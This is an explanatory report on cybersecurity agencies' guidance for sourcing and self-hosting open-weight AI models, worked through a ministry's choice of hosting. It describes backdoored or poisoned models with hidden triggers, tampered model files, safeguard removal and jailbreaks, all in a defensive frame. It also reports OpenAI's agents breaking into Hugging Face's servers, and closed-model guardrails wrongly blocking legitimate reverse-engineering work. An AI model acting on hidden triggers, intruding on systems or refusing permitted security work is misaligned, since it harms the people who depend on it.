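# Cybersecurity agencies' guidance on sourcing and deploying open-weight AI models

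## The agencies, their documents and what they cover

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights are the numerical parameters that a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024), a guide from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, defines a weight as the coefficient on a connection between two neurons in the network, which training adjusts. A large language model (LLM), which responds to text with text, typically has billions of weights. An organisation that has the weights can self-host the model, meaning run it on infrastructure the organisation controls. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and usually sells access through an online service.

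Lower cost is a large part of the appeal of open-weight models. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* cites a Capgemini survey in which nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more of these models over the next year. It also reports that the neobank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models.

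The saving brings extra work. Providers of closed models frequently run guardrails and security monitoring, whereas people who download weights often get only the files and may have to supply those controls themselves. Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA give this warning in a joint paper, which Help Net Security describes in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). Whoever holds the weights can also alter or remove the model's safety behaviour, and the developer cannot undo the release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate such models, makes this point central to its account of the risk.

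The cybersecurity agencies of France, Germany, the UK, Australia and Canada have all published advice that organisations sourcing or deploying open-weight models can use. But they wrote very little of it with such models in mind, so readers have to work out which documents apply to downloaded model files, and how far.

### What a download contains

A downloaded model is normally a folder of files. The weights take up nearly all the space and are often split across several very large files. A short configuration file lists the model's dimensions (how many layers, how wide each one is) so that the loading software can arrange the weights into a working network. The tokeniser holds the vocabulary and the rules for cutting text into tokens, the numbered fragments that the network takes as input. The chat template is a small script that joins the operator's instructions, the user's messages and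 the model's earlier replies into a single text, with markers in the same places as in training. Some folders also hold program code, usually because the model has an unusual design that standard software cannot build without it.

An attacker can therefore tamper with other files in the folder without changing the weights. In its guidance on AI supply chains, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns about malicious code added during serialisation, which packs a model into a file for storage or transfer. It also warns that code in a post-install script or preprocessing method can have much the same effect with minimal user input.

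Many organisations get the folder from a model hub, a public website where users upload and download models and datasets. Hugging Face is the best known. A hub may host many derivative models alongside the developer's own release. These are copies that someone, often with no connection to the developer, has fine-tuned (trained further on new data), merged with another model or compressed to fit smaller hardware. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA caution that these changes can weaken a model's built-in protections without reducing its performance on tasks. Users may therefore not notice the weakening in ordinary use.

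Open-weight models also disclose less than open-source ones, although people often use the two terms as synonyms. According to Cybernews, an open-source model comes with its weights, source code and full training data, while the developers of the more common open-weight models keep the training data and training code secret. This matters for security because a defender can check ordinary open-source software by reading the source, compiling it and comparing the result with what the supplier shipped. Open-weight models don't allow an equivalent check, since nobody can spot a hidden behaviour in several billion numbers by eye, and outsiders can't repeat the training without the data and training code.

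The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes something like the software ideal, a "reproducible build", in which developers release a model's components with build instructions so that users can assemble and verify the model themselves. A release of weights alone falls well short of that, because users get broad freedom to run and change the model but only a rather limited ability to audit it. Researchers at the security company F5 Labs, quoted by Help Net Security on Chinese open-weight models, complain that users have no guarantee of the training pipeline's integrity.

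### The five agencies and where their advice binds

France's ANSSI and Germany's BSI (the Federal Office for Information Security) are civilian bodies that defend information systems. ANSSI answers to the French prime minister's office and the BSI to the German interior ministry. The other three are signals intelligence agencies or parts of them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (the Cyber Centre) is part of the Communications Security Establishment. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) is itself an intelligence agency and publishes its security advice through its Australian Cyber Security Centre. All five help protect government systems, assist with serious incidents and publish advice for everyone else.

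The agencies' parent organisations help to explain which agencies publish together. Australia, Canada and the UK belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes New Zealand and the United States, and their agencies regularly publish with two American ones, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Guidance that one agency writes and others endorse is called co-sealed guidance. ANSSI and the BSI, whose countries are outside the alliance, join when a wider group of agencies signs.

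Almost none of this advice binds anyone by itself. ANSSI offers its recommendations "as is" and asks an organisation's own IT administrators or security managers to validate them before use. Its guide creates no legal duty, even though it says an AI system "must be configured" so that it cannot carry out critical actions automatically. Germany's BSI wrote *Generative AI Models* (2025) to raise basic security awareness among companies and public authorities and to give them a foundation for risk analysis. The Australian Cyber Security Centre leaves each organisation to prioritise measures based on its own risk assessment.

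Binding requirements come from other documents and mostly apply to governments. ASD's Information Security Manual is mandatory for Australian government agencies, according to iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says*. ASD's AI supply chain guidance refers readers to the manual for the security of information systems in general. An Australian government agency that self-hosts a model must therefore follow the manual for the underlying systems, while the AI-specific guidance remains advice. In France, ANSSI writes that public administrations must apply rule R9 of "Cloud au centre", a government circular on the use of cloud services, when they host an AI system. That obligation comes from the circular, and for French companies the same ANSSI page is only a recommendation.

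### The main documents and who signed them

Most of the joint texts build on *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which the NCSC and CISA released in November 2023, mainly for people who build AI systems. Two more joint texts followed in early 2024. *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, led by ASD, is an introduction to the risks for organisations that use AI. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, led by the NSA, covers running AI systems that somebody else developed, which is closer to the position of a self-hosting organisation. In 2025 the NSA and its partners added guidance on AI data security, which covers protecting the data used to train and run a model.

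For the Paris AI Action Summit, ANSSI led work on a separate document, *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), which explicitly builds on the 2023 guidelines. The newest large document is ASD's guidance on the AI supply chain. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security announced its part in that guidance in *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence*.

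| Date | Document | Lead | Other signatories | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* | NCSC (UK) and CISA (US) | Over 20 organisations took part; ANSSI co-signed | Wider than the Five Eyes |
| Jan 2024 | *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* | ASD | Agencies inside and outside the Five Eyes | Wider than the Five Eyes |
| Apr 2024 | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | NSA (US) | Five Eyes partners | Five Eyes |
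| 29 Apr 2024 | *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* | ANSSI | None | France only |
| 21 Jan 2025 (this edition) | *Generative AI Models* | BSI | None | Germany only |
| Feb 2025 | *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* | ANSSI | 19 agencies from 18 countries, including the BSI, the NCSC and the Cyber Centre | Wider than the Five Eyes |
| May 2025 | *AI Data Security* | NSA (US) | Five Eyes partners | Five Eyes |
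| 16 Oct 2025, updated 5 Mar 2026 | *Artificial intelligence and machine learning – Supply chain risks and mitigations* | ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre | The Cyber Centre, the NCSC, the NSA and the agencies of New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Singapore | Wider than the Five Eyes |

ASD did not sign the French risk analysis, and neither ANSSI nor the BSI signed the Australian supply chain guidance. The NCSC and the Cyber Centre signed both. The two texts agree on much of what matters to someone downloading a model, so the missing signatures don't imply a dispute. Both recommend secure file formats and checking the integrity of model files, for instance. However, neither text can be treated as the common position of all five agencies.

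The documents differ in scope. ANSSI's guide covers the architecture of systems built on LLMs, mainly for summarising documents, retrieving information, running chatbots and writing code. It excludes data quality and model performance, and leaves privacy and intellectual property to other bodies. BSI covers image and video generators as well as LLMs, and revises its publication continually. The changes listed in the German edition include a table that matches countermeasures to risks (BSI, 2024).

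ANSSI's risk analysis is much shorter and higher-level. It sets out five main scenarios, from a compromise of the hosting infrastructure to staff relying too much on AI, and adds a checklist. The Australian Cyber Security Centre covers the supply chain by component (training data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, third-party services). For each data and model risk, it includes a key question for buyers to ask vendors, such as how an organisation verifies that a saved model is not compromised.

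ANSSI's web page *Artificial intelligence (AI)* gives the date of the generative AI guide as 27 September 2024 and that of the risk analysis as 7 February 2024. These differ from the dates in the table, which come from the documents themselves. The English version of the guide is a courtesy translation, and the French text prevails where the two conflict. The page also lists later international work that ANSSI helped to lead, including August 2025 design principles for LLM-based systems and a May 2026 text on software bills of materials for AI (structured lists of a system's components).

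### How the guidance refers to open-weight models

The agencies' guidance mostly does not refer to open-weight models by that name. The term "open-weight" does not appear in ANSSI's 2024 guide. ANSSI writes instead of "a model trained by a third party", and in the 2025 risk analysis ANSSI and its partners list "pre-trained model providers" among the suppliers an attacker might exploit. The Australian Cyber Security Centre uses "pre-trained models" and "third-party" systems and components, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security uses the same terms in its announcement. The subtitle of *Security of AI-Systems*, a study by Germany's BSI, refers to "external data or trained models". *Deploying AI Systems Securely* is about "externally developed" systems. These are supply chain terms, which describe where a component came from regardless of whether the public can download it.

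This general wording is defensible because a poisoned model is dangerous whether it came from a public hub or from a contractor under a confidentiality agreement, and general advice goes out of date more slowly. But "third-party model" then covers both an online service, where the company pays a supplier it can call, and files downloaded from a hub, where it may have no contract with anyone.

Some of the advice depends on having a supplier to deal with. The Australian Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to examine their vendors' security, ensure that suppliers report vulnerabilities and write security requirements into contracts. A company that downloaded its model from a hub may have no supplier to contact. Other parts of the same guidance apply directly to such a company, such as the advice to validate a model when retrieving it and to treat everything from the web as untrusted.

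Of the 35 recommendations in the French guide, published by ANSSI, the last two concern online services run by other companies, so they matter little for a self-hosted model. Two more, on choosing and protecting training data, apply only if the organisation trains or fine-tunes a model itself. Most of the rest still apply when someone else trained the model, because hosting, isolation, filtering and logging look much the same.

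Searches up to December 2026 found no document devoted to open-weight models from the NCSC, the BSI, ASD or the Cyber Centre. ANSSI's list of AI publications, whose latest entry dates from May 2026, includes no title on the subject either. The nearest equivalent is the Microsoft and NVIDIA paper, which, according to Help Net Security, sorts the risks into five categories and 30 more specific types. The paper is useful, but it has no official standing, and both companies have products to sell to the organisations they are advising.

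The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body separate from the NCSC, researches the risks of advanced AI and writes explicitly about open-weight models. Its *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* covers methods and open problems in managing the risks these models pose. It does not include instructions for IT departments on installing one safely.

### Threat assessments of freely available models

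The agencies discuss open models much more readily in their threat assessments, which cover attackers, than in their guidance. A criminal gang's use of a downloaded model to write malware does not make a hospital's copy of the same model any less safe to use, though the assessments are easy to misread that way.

The NCSC published assessments of AI's effect on the cyber threat in January 2024 and May 2025. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a commentary from a British defence think tank, summarises the agency's judgement that AI will "almost certainly" keep making intrusions more effective and efficient, and that the spread of open-source and commercially available models will lower the barrier to entry for more kinds of attacker. RUSI adds that most documented criminal use so far has involved closed-weight models, so the concern about open ones is still largely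 a forecast.

ANSSI was more sceptical at the start of 2026. In *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (2026), it judged that most generative AI systems, whether commercial, open-source or sold in criminal forums, were probably still too unstable and limited to quickly find large numbers of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that nobody has yet published or patched). It drew on researchers' tests of about fifty AI systems, only three of which produced a working exploit, after many hours. ANSSI also knew of no confirmed case of an attacker exploiting a zero-day that generative AI had discovered.

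That part of the assessment quickly became dated. According to RUSI, by May 2026 Google was reporting that criminals were preparing a mass-exploitation campaign around a zero-day exploit, and it had high confidence that they had developed the exploit with AI's help.

The BSI was more pessimistic in August 2026, when a spokesperson told the newspaper *Handelsblatt* that leading developers' models had shown great potential for finding vulnerabilities and could now use what they found to carry out successful attack steps. The spokesperson said criminals would try to use this, and that the same applied in principle to freely available models. According to dts Nachrichtenagentur's news report on the remarks, *Behörden warnen vor wachsender KI-Cybergefahr* (2026), the BSI added that computing needs and costs still limit criminals' use of the most powerful models, though cheaper hardware and more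 efficient systems should lower that hurdle. The agency advised companies to use AI themselves to look for flaws in their software and to install security updates promptly.

ASD and the Cyber Centre have spoken mainly through the Five Eyes alliance. In a joint statement in 2026, the alliance's agencies warned that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. According to iTnews, the measures they urged were all for defenders: expose fewer systems, patch faster, replace legacy systems, tighten access controls and rehearse the response to a breach. Risky Business' newsletter commentary *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* treats the statement as an admission that nobody can now confine these capabilities to well-meaning users, and links it to the progress of open-weight models. That seems a fair inference,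 but it is not the agencies' wording. The NCSC's later warnings also put the burden on defenders. Its *Cyber chief* (2026), published that November, called for urgent investment in resilience.

ANSSI's assessment includes one threat to people who use open models. ANSSI warns that some openly available models for generating code may be malicious or compromised, and may install a backdoor on the user's machine as soon as the user downloads them. This warning is more relevant to an organisation choosing a model than what the agencies have written about criminals.

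None of the five agencies appears to have opposed open release. The closest any of their leaders came to an objection was an ambiguous response by the BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that finds hidden software flaws, and kept it from general release. ZDFheute's *Claude Mythos von Anthropic* reports that she asked whether and for how long such powerful tools would be available on the open market, and said that this raised questions of national and European security and sovereignty. She may have been worried about proliferation, but her mention of sovereignty suggests at least as much worry that Germany might lose access.

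German politicians and Britain's AISI have used sharper language. dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Sicherheitspolitiker warnen vor Risiken offener KI-Modelle* (2026) quotes members of the Bundestag from three parties who expect open models to make attacks easier. One of them, Konstantin von Notz of the Greens, also credits those models with strengthening transparency and digital sovereignty. AISI writes that releasing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", but it also calls open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI".

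## Deciding whether to host the model yourself

Suppose a ministry wants to use an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters (weights) to summarise its internal documents. None of the documents is secret, but some contain personal data, draft contracts or legal advice. Only ministry staff will use the system. They could paste the documents into a public chatbot, or the ministry could sign a contract with a general cloud company, rent space from a cloud provider with a government security qualification, or run the model on its own servers.

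A ministry could realistically host a model of this size, since one machine with several data-centre graphics processors can run it. Software usually stores each weight in two bytes, so 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes of graphics memory. Compressing them to half a byte each reduces this to about 35 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. The model also needs working memory for each document. With the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 70B, that is about 0.33 megabytes per token, or nearly 10 gigabytes for a report of 30,000 tokens. The largest open-weight models have more than ten times as many weights and cost far more to run.

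### What the agencies say about hosting

Of the five agencies, ANSSI gives the most specific advice on hosting. It tells organisations never to send sensitive data to AI services that are open to the public, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepL and Perplexity (R34). Its list of sensitive data includes classified and restricted government information, protected research, personal data, passwords, access keys and a company's contractual, legal and financial data. Many of the ministry's documents would fall under it.

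ANSSI reasons that sending a document to such a service is the same as putting it on the provider's storage. The customer has to trust the provider to keep each client's data separate. ANSSI also wrote in 2024 that most services collect what users send and use it to improve their models. This is somewhat out of date for business customers, because large providers now usually promise not to train on business data by default, although customers have little means of checking that promise.

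For AI systems in general, ANSSI asks for hosting that matches the project's security needs, especially confidentiality and integrity (R11). The rule covers training, deployment (when the organisation integrates and tests the system) and production (when people use it). ANSSI wants organisations to apply it most strictly to training because it sees major threats there. But the developer of a downloaded model has already trained it in an environment the user never saw, so the ministry can apply R11 only to the later phases and to any retraining of its own.

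ANSSI does not forbid the public cloud, meaning internet hosting shared by several customers. It recommends a provider qualified under SecNumCloud, its own security standard for cloud services, if the data is sensitive, the system is critical to the organisation's work, or the users are not trusted (R14). The ministry trusts its users, but its documents are sensitive, so R14 applies.

ANSSI is less clear about paid contracts under which an AI company runs the model and promises confidentiality. The examples in R34 are mostly popular public tools, but ANSSI's reason, that the customer "does not control the generative AI service", applies equally to paid services. A cautious reader would treat paid services the same way unless they run on SecNumCloud-qualified hosting.

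The other agencies mostly give advice for each arrangement without ranking them. The risks of language models listed in the BSI's *Generative AI Models* include dependence on the model's developer or operator and a lack of confidentiality for what users enter. ASD wrote *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* for organisations that host their own systems and for those that use systems hosted by a third party, and its questions about privacy, privileged access and incident response apply to both.

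The NCSC and CISA took the same approach in their 2023 guidelines. Digital Watch's copy, *US-UK Guidelines for secure AI system development*, is mainly for providers of AI systems, whether they use models "hosted by an organisation" or reach a model through an external API, an interface that lets one program call another. For external APIs, the NCSC and CISA ask for controls on data leaving the organisation, such as making users confirm before they send anything potentially sensitive.

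The NCSC came closest to comparing the options in a March 2023 blog post about ChatGPT. It advised against giving sensitive information to public models. It thought self-hosted models would probably be very expensive but might be suitable for handling an organisation's data after a security assessment.

*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, by the NSA and its partners, covers AI systems that an organisation runs on its own premises or in a private cloud. It excludes organisations that only use a system someone else has deployed, so it gives detailed advice on how to self-host but no recommendation on whether to do it. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists it as a reference. Canada's Cyber Centre signed this document as well as the ASD and NCSC ones, so its published position on hosting is largely the one it shares with those agencies.

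The Canadian government has been more enthusiastic about open-source AI than its cybersecurity agency has. According to Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026), Canada's 2026 national AI strategy presents open-source AI as an alternative to dependence on a few proprietary systems, partly because organisations can adapt and deploy it locally. But the strategy is economic policy, and its reasons include lower costs and more competition.

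None of the five agencies explicitly calls self-hosting a security benefit. The NCSC gives it conditional approval, and ANSSI only implies a preference for it, on the grounds that sensitive documents are safer on machines an organisation controls if it can't verify a provider's confidentiality. That inference is sound for confidentiality but doesn't extend to patching or monitoring, which a large provider may well do better than a ministry. The agencies were probably right not to declare one arrangement safer in general.

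### Confidentiality and foreign law

A provider's computers normally have to hold the user's text in readable form while the model processes it. Encryption protects the text in transit, but after that the customer mostly depends on the contract and on the provider's honesty and competence. Self-hosting removes this exposure, and the agencies' advice supports this effect of self-hosting more directly than any other.

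Providers can also change their terms. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company introduced compulsory 30-day retention of customer data with Fable 5, one of its most capable models, to research and counter attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic admitted that the change harmed its relations with customers. A customer whose rules forbid outside storage would have had to stop using the model or break those rules. An organisation that hosts its own model sets the retention period itself.

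Outsiders may still be able to see the data even if the ministry owns the hardware. A supplier may, for example, keep remote administration rights or receive backups and telemetry (automatic reports on how a system is running). TechRadar's *Five questions to test whether an AI stack is truly under your control*, an opinion piece by a company founder, recommends identifying who operates the network, identity system, encryption keys and logs. The ministry would need to do this before claiming that its documents never leave the building.

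Whether a foreign government can legally obtain data depends more on who operates the servers than on where they are. Under the US CLOUD Act, a provider subject to US law may have to disclose data under valid legal process even if its servers are abroad, according to Entrepreneur's *Nvidia's Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything*. A ministry that rents servers in its own capital from an American company could therefore still have its data disclosed under US law. Hosting the model on the ministry's own servers removes this route to the data, because no foreign company holds the documents.

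SecNumCloud offers some of the same protection to organisations that rent. Version 3.2 of its requirements, which ANSSI cites in its guide, includes measures against access under non-European law, such as requiring a head office in the EU and limiting foreign shareholdings. The BSI's criteria for cloud services, known as C5, are weaker on this point because they require providers to disclose which jurisdictions they fall under but don't disqualify them for falling under a foreign one.

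The nationality of the model's developer matters much less for confidentiality. A Chinese or American company that publishes weights receives no data from people who run them elsewhere, unless the download also contains code that sends data out. In this respect, a downloaded Chinese model differs from the Chinese online services that several governments have banned from official devices.

### Withdrawal of service and foreign control

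A provider can stop serving its customers, and a government can force it to. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and its related model Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it therefore had to disable both models for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

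The letter did not give details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. It replied that the technique had been used to find only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Customers were not involved in the dispute and had no time to prepare.

The government relaxed its controls in stages, first letting Anthropic release Mythos to more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies. Global access to Fable returned at the end of the month (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A foreign ministry that relied on Fable would have been without it for about two and a half weeks.

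Self-hosting removes this danger. Once the ministry has the weights on its disks, the developer can't turn them off and an export order can't delete them. But the case is weaker evidence for self-hosting a 70-billion-parameter model than it looks, because Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, and a service that summarises documents might well have used one of those. An organisation that needs the most capable closed models can't replace them by downloading a smaller open one.

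A downloaded copy also doesn't guarantee access to the next version. According to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, Beijing is reportedly considering restrictions on overseas access to China's most capable systems. If it applied them to published weights, existing copies would keep working but would gradually fall behind newer models. New graphics processors could also become hard to obtain, and a failed processor or a bad update at the ministry can cause an outage. ANSSI says every project should include a way to do the work without AI if the system fails or becomes unavailable (R15), a precaution that covers all of these cases. For the ministry, that could mean having staff write the summaries.

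Less than two months after the US order, Australia's cybersecurity agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), advised company boards to assess the risk of relying on AI providers, including "foreign ownership, control and influence". This is one of four key actions in advice it wrote with the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD). The agency says boards should ask management whether the company depends on vendors without enough oversight, and whether it can see how secure its suppliers' suppliers are. In its own summary, AICD says boards should test decisions on vendor choice and try to understand any "strategic and sovereign risks".

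ASD and AICD do not mention the Anthropic case. iTnews' *Foreign control of AI vendors a board-level risk, ASD says* notes that they give no particular reason for the advice, but mentions it alongside the US order. The timing makes a connection plausible. The article also shows that boards have few alternatives. Nearly all the leading developers are American, China is the only other country with several competitive ones, and France's Mistral is one of the few credible independents elsewhere. Changing supplier may therefore only replace one foreign government's influence with another's.

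Open-weight models are a partial solution, though the advice doesn't present them as one. The foreign developer of a self-hosted model can't read the user's documents or cut off the service, but it still influences the model's output through what the model learned in training. OpenMined cites an analysis by Stanford HAI, a university research institute, and DigiChina, which studies Chinese technology policy. They found that users can often remove the censorship guardrails from Chinese models fairly easily, but that deeper biases and state-aligned preferences may survive. A ministry that uses a model to summarise diplomatic reports could be harmed more by a slanted summary than by two weeks without the model.

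### Changes that the provider makes to the model

Providers of online models replace and adjust them, sometimes with little or no notice. An update can alter the format, tone or accuracy of the answers even when the customer has changed nothing. If the ministry had tested the old version on several hundred documents, it would have to notice the change and repeat the tests.

Self-hosting removes the provider's ability to do this, because the weights stay the same until the organisation replaces them. Entrepreneur notes that compression, inference software, prompts and settings can still alter the output, but the organisation controls when those change. It can schedule an upgrade and keep the old version in case the new one performs worse.

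Updates can also change an AI tool's access rights, so when an organisation connects an outside tool to its email or document stores, ANSSI recommends checking those rights at activation and then regularly, for example every month (R35). An organisation that hosts the model itself avoids unexpected changes by a remote supplier but still has to check the updates it installs.

This stability also means that the old model's faults remain. When an online provider corrects a weakness, its customers normally get the correction automatically. Organisations that host their own model have to learn that a better version exists, test it and install it, and an understaffed organisation may leave a flawed model running for years.

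### Poisoned weights and server flaws

Self-hosting doesn't remove the risk that somebody poisoned the model during training, which online services share. Downloading a model adds opportunities for tampering after training, on a model hub or in a derivative. ANSSI warns that an untrusted third party can train a model to react unexpectedly to a particular query, and suggests auditing such a model or keeping it out of critical applications. An organisation that holds the weights can test the model's internal workings, which an online service normally doesn't permit.

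Self-hosting shifts responsibility for server flaws from the provider to the user, which probably adds risk for many organisations. An online provider patches its inference servers for all its customers at once. The ministry would have to hear about each flaw, test the fix and install it. It would also depend on libraries, drivers, filters and monitoring tools that the provider used to maintain. As TechRadar puts it, "Open weights may remove one dependency while introducing several others." However, an internal service for a few hundred staff can run on a closed network, where outside attackers have far fewer ways to reach it than they would a public website.

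### Controls that pass to the user

The October 2026 paper from Microsoft and NVIDIA focuses on the provider's safeguards that an organisation loses when it hosts a model itself. Scovetta (2026), writing for Microsoft in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, introduces the paper as a source of shared risk definitions, evaluations and controls. "Weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk," the two companies write, according to Help Net Security. They argue that the risk depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it, and that open and closed models share many of the same risks.

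A provider can enforce its safeguards because it sits between the model and the user. Microsoft and NVIDIA say that once people run the weights on their own machines, the provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable".

The two companies recommend input filtering, output moderation, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight. They prefer these controls partly because an organisation can update them quickly, whereas retraining a model and redistributing its weights may take longer than attackers need. In the ministry's case, access restrictions would stop staff in one department from summarising another's personnel files. A rate limit would slow an intruder who used a stolen account to work through the whole archive. For human oversight, an official would read the source before relying on a summary for a decision.

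The loss is easy to exaggerate, because the ministry's staff would see only a web page. They couldn't edit the model behind it, and its trained refusals would still work on most ordinary requests, along with whatever filters the ministry had added. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, who says that the safeguards on open-weight models "can be bypassed" and are "effectively meaningless". That is fair when a user holds the weights and wants to remove the safeguards.

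Many safeguards that providers advertise address problems a summarising service seldom has. CBS News reports that Anthropic detected and banned accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. For an internal summariser, losing that protection would probably matter less than losing monitoring for stolen accounts and for instructions hidden in documents.

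A provider's safeguards can obstruct security work. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face's investigators needed AI help with reverse engineering (working out how the attackers' tools functioned). According to CBS News, the guardrails on advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, misclassified the work as an attempted exploit and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. A security team may therefore have good reason to keep a self-hosted model ready, even if the rest of the organisation uses an online service.

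Self-hosting can remove legal protections as well as technical ones. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, warns that self-hosted models may lack the indemnities that many hosted services offer, under which the provider agrees to cover certain losses. This applies to harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory output as well as copyright claims. Cooley recommends human review, documentation and technical checks, and deciding in advance how to handle liability if no provider will share it.

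Some outside help with the missing controls is becoming available. On 1 December 2026 NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a free set of tools developed with Microsoft and other partners. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, it combines shared risk definitions with evaluations, and with further training to reduce the weaknesses that the evaluations find. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has built the definitions into a safety index that compares open and closed models on both harmful and legitimate requests. The legitimate requests are useful because the ministry needs a model that won't refuse to summarise an ordinary police report. But a public index can't reproduce the ministry's documents or its access rules, and NVIDIA's tools are too new to have much of a track record.

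### Four options for the ministry

The table below applies these points to the ministry. In the "contracted cloud" option, a general cloud company runs the 70-billion-parameter model for the ministry. In the "qualified cloud" option, the ministry rents graphics processors from a SecNumCloud-qualified provider and installs the model itself. With the public service, the ministry would use whatever model the provider offers.

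| Question | Public service | Contracted cloud | Qualified cloud | Own servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could read the documents? | The AI provider | The cloud company, within the limits of the contract | The host has physical control, under audited restrictions | The ministry's administrators and any supplier with remote access |
| Can foreign law reach them? | Yes, if the provider is foreign | Yes, if the company is foreign, even with local servers | The qualification includes measures against it | Not through a cloud provider |
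| Who can withdraw the service? | The provider or its government | The provider or its government, though the ministry can take the public weights elsewhere | The host, though the ministry can move its copy | Nobody outside, but the ministry's own hardware can fail |
| Who decides when the model changes? | The provider | The provider, unless the contract fixes a version | The ministry | The ministry |
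| Who checks the weights for tampering? | The provider | Mainly the cloud company | The ministry | The ministry |
| Who patches the inference server? | The provider | The cloud company | The ministry | The ministry |
| Who supplies filters and monitoring? | Mainly the provider | Both, depending on the contract | Mainly the ministry | The ministry |
| How does it fit ANSSI's advice? | R34 rules it out for sensitive data | R14 prefers a qualified provider for sensitive data | It follows R14 | R11 permits it if the security matches the data |

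The public service is the easiest option to reject, because staff would be sending personal data and draft contracts to the kind of tool that ANSSI excludes. But a ban is unlikely to work by itself. ANSSI recognises that these tools are tempting and easy to use, and if the ministry offers no alternative, some staff will probably paste documents into a chatbot anyway.

A contracted cloud has more in its favour than the French advice suggests. The company patches the servers, and because the weights are public, the ministry could move the same model to another host if the relationship broke down, which a customer of a closed model usually can't do. For published reports or other harmless material, a contracted cloud may well be the best choice. For the documents in this example, R14 points towards a qualified provider, and using a foreign cloud company doesn't remove the legal exposure.

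A SecNumCloud-qualified cloud suits a ministry that has sensitive documents but no data centre of its own, because the ministry keeps control over the model without buying hardware. The qualification covers the host's service but not what the customer installs on it, so it doesn't show that a model is free of tampering.

Government bodies already use the remaining option. ITZBund, the German federal government's IT service provider, offers federal authorities an AI portal called KIPITZ, which runs open-weight language models in ITZBund's own data centres. This shows that the arrangement is practical for ordinary office work, at least when many authorities share the equipment and the specialists who run it. A single ministry that bought two servers would not have ITZBund's staff. The example also does not show that the arrangement is more secure than a good contracted service.

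The choice between the qualified cloud and the ministry's own servers should probably depend on staffing. In both cases the ministry has to check the model, patch the inference software and watch for misuse. With its own servers, it also has to maintain the hardware and keep it physically secure. Running its own servers makes sense if the ministry, or a government IT provider acting for it, already runs sensitive systems and has people on call. If not, the qualified cloud is the better choice because fewer of these jobs will go undone.

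The ministry in this example has such a team and chooses to run the model on its own servers, so it has to find a trustworthy copy itself.

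## Choosing a model and verifying the copy

The ministry has to choose a developer whose model it is willing to run, then check that the files on its servers are the ones that developer published. The agencies' advice is fairly precise on checking files but much vaguer on choosing a developer.

### Judging the developer

The Australian Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to use models from "trusted and reputable providers where possible". It calls this a simple and effective way to reduce the risk of poisoned or altered models, though it adds that some risk remains. It also says to "treat all content sourced from the web as untrusted", which includes nearly all open-weight models. Organisations can follow both pieces of advice by trusting the developer but not the downloaded file. A well-known company has little reason to sabotage its own model, but somebody else may have altered the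 copy on the hub or uploaded a fake under a similar name.

ASD suggests looking at who owns the supplier, which categories and sources of training data it discloses, whether it has published safety evaluations and bias tests, and which limitations it admits. ASD does not say which developers it considers reputable or what a developer has to do to qualify.

Ownership is the easiest of these to check. The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely*, a checklist for staff, recommends looking for verified status on the hub, comparing the linked website with the hub account, reading the account's history and searching for the organisation elsewhere. These steps establish that the publisher exists and has a reputation to lose. ASD warns that a supplier's ownership may change and affect a model's performance or bias. A new owner can't alter a copy the ministry already holds, but the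 ministry should check ownership again before accepting the next version.

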